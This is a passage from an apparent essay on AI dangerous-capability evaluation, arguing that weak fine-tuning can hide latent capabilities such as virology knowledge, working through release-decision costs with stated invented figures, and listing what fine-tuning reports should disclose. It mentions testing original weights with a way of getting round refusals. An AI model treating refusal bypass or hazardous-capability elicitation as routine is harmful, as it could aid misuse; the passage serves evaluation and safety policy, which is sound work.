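The opposite error is underclaiming, or treating a failure after weak elicitation as proof that a model lacks a capability. *Propaganda or Science* comes close to this when it argues in an aside that, if virology papers taught Llama 2 nothing, this is evidence that fine-tuning on papers won't much improve a model released without virology training, and that such models are safe to publish. But Llama 2 may have gained nothing because it had already been trained on much of the public literature, which a filtered model would not have been. The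 attempt also cost only about $20, and an adversary who spent a thousand times as much might get a different result.

A clearer case in the 56-model comparison is the Pythia family, in which every model, whatever its size, scored no better than chance on the standard tests. Someone who tested only the original models would have concluded that larger Pythia models were no better than smaller ones. After fine-tuning, Pythia's scores rose with pretraining computation much as those of two newer families did. More generally, the older models began to beat guessing on MMLU at around $10^{22}$ operations of pretraining, but after training on 64,000 examples they began to do so at around $6 \times 10^{20}$, about one seventeenth as much.

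Failure after fine-tuning can mislead too. *GDPevo* (2026), which tests whether AI agents improve with experience of business tasks, describes how the choice of training tasks can make either success or failure misleading. An agent may improve only by reusing a template if the training tasks directly demonstrate the test procedure, whereas a lack of improvement after training on unrelated tasks doesn't show that the agent cannot learn.

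The evaluator's training may also have damaged the model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which studies harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning, flags any fine-tuned model whose general capability score falls more than 5 points below the original's. Donoway and colleagues note that excess description length can be negative on average if training makes a model worse at predicting new examples. A failed attempt that shows either sign is poor evidence about the original weights.

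With the invented figures from the release decision, underclaiming leads to a larger loss than overclaiming. A developer that puts $p$ at 0.06 when it should be 0.3 publishes the model and loses 20 units on average. A developer that makes the opposite mistake loses at most 4 units, a fifth as much, and can still release the model later.

Much of the difference arises because nobody can recall the weights. If the developer could withdraw the model at the first sign of misuse and avoid nine tenths of the loss, a release at $p = 0.3$ would be worth about 7 units, ignoring the benefits lost by withdrawing it, and the mistake would hardly matter.

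This doesn't justify withholding every model that fine-tuning can make dangerous. If evaluators overclaimed more than five times as often as they underclaimed, overclaiming would do more harm in total. A developer can usually do better by delaying the release to find out where the capability came from. Suppose the developer thinks estimates of 0.06 and 0.3 are equally likely to be right. Releasing at once is worth −8 units on average, and never releasing is worth 0. Suppose also that a few months of experiments would show which estimate is right but reduce the benefit of release from 10 units to 9. The developer would then release only if the estimate of 0.06 was right, and the release would be worth 3. Waiting is therefore worth 1.5 on average, more than either alternative.

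### What a report on fine-tuning should state

Many of these mistakes are possible only because evaluators publish too little about what they did. A report that credits a model with a latent capability, or clears it of one, should give at least the following:

- **The elicitation budget.** This should include how many training runs the evaluators tried before choosing one. Without the budget, readers can't tell a serious failure from a $20 one, and nobody can apply a budget rule.
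- **The source of the data.** Readers need to know who made the training data, whether the public can get them, what it would cost to replace them and how closely they resemble the test.
- **An untuned baseline.** The evaluators should test the original weights with the same tools, and with some way of getting round refusals.
- **The same training applied to a weaker model.** If the weaker model improves nearly as much, the data probably supplied most of the gain.

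Developers can already check how closely training data resemble a test. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for copied passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. *GDPevo* goes further and specifies which parts of each test the training tasks prepare an agent for, and what changes at test time. A similar record for a hazardous subject would show whether a fine-tuned model had only learned to pass one benchmark.

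A released chat model may not be a true untuned baseline, because its developer may already have trained it on the task. *Task Contamination* (2023) examined the training data for Vicuna and Alpaca, two models fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA by other groups. Vicuna's data included 33 examples of a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, and Vicuna beat LLaMA on that task by 10.6%. Alpaca, whose data included no such examples, beat LLaMA by 3.1%. The two models differ in other ways, so the examples may not explain the whole difference, but a tester would have been wrong to assume that Vicuna had not been trained on the task. A study with human participants also needs a baseline for them, which for the Llama 2 hackathon would have been the group with only the internet.

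For the weaker model, *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) offers a useful design, although its purpose was to forecast the capabilities of larger models. The researchers fine-tuned models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters on the same tasks, using copies saved at several points during pretraining, and varied the amount of fine-tuning data for the smallest model. An evaluator who did this with a hazardous subject would see whether the gain depended mainly on the model or on the data.

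Training the original model on harmless text with the same settings also helps. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* uses matched controls like this, which share the studied model's configuration and random seed and differ only in the answers they train on. The table gives invented scores for a test on which guessing earns 25.

| Model and training | If the capability was hidden | If the data supplied it |
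|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 25 | 25 |
| Original model, harmless text | 52 | 26 |
| Original model, specialists' data | 60 | 60 |
| Weaker model, specialists' data | 31 | 57 |

In both cases, the original model's score rises from 25 to 60 after training on the specialists' data, so readers would need the results of the other two runs to tell the cases apart.

Real results will often be less clear. A weaker model may gain little because it learns slowly, even if the stronger model had no hidden knowledge, so a low score of 31 proves less than a high score of 57. Harmless text can also fail to bring out a well-hidden capability. The comparison can be expensive, too. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models generally need a lot of fine-tuning before the comparison is fair, and for many tasks suitable data are costly or don't exist.

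Evaluators in biology have another reason to withhold details, because a full description of the data could help someone rebuild it. But none of the four items requires them to publish the data itself. Gopal and colleagues withheld their detailed chat logs and invited readers with legitimate interests to ask for more of them. An evaluator could similarly publish the budget, the scores and a general description of the data, and let a government laboratory or an independent auditor check the rest.
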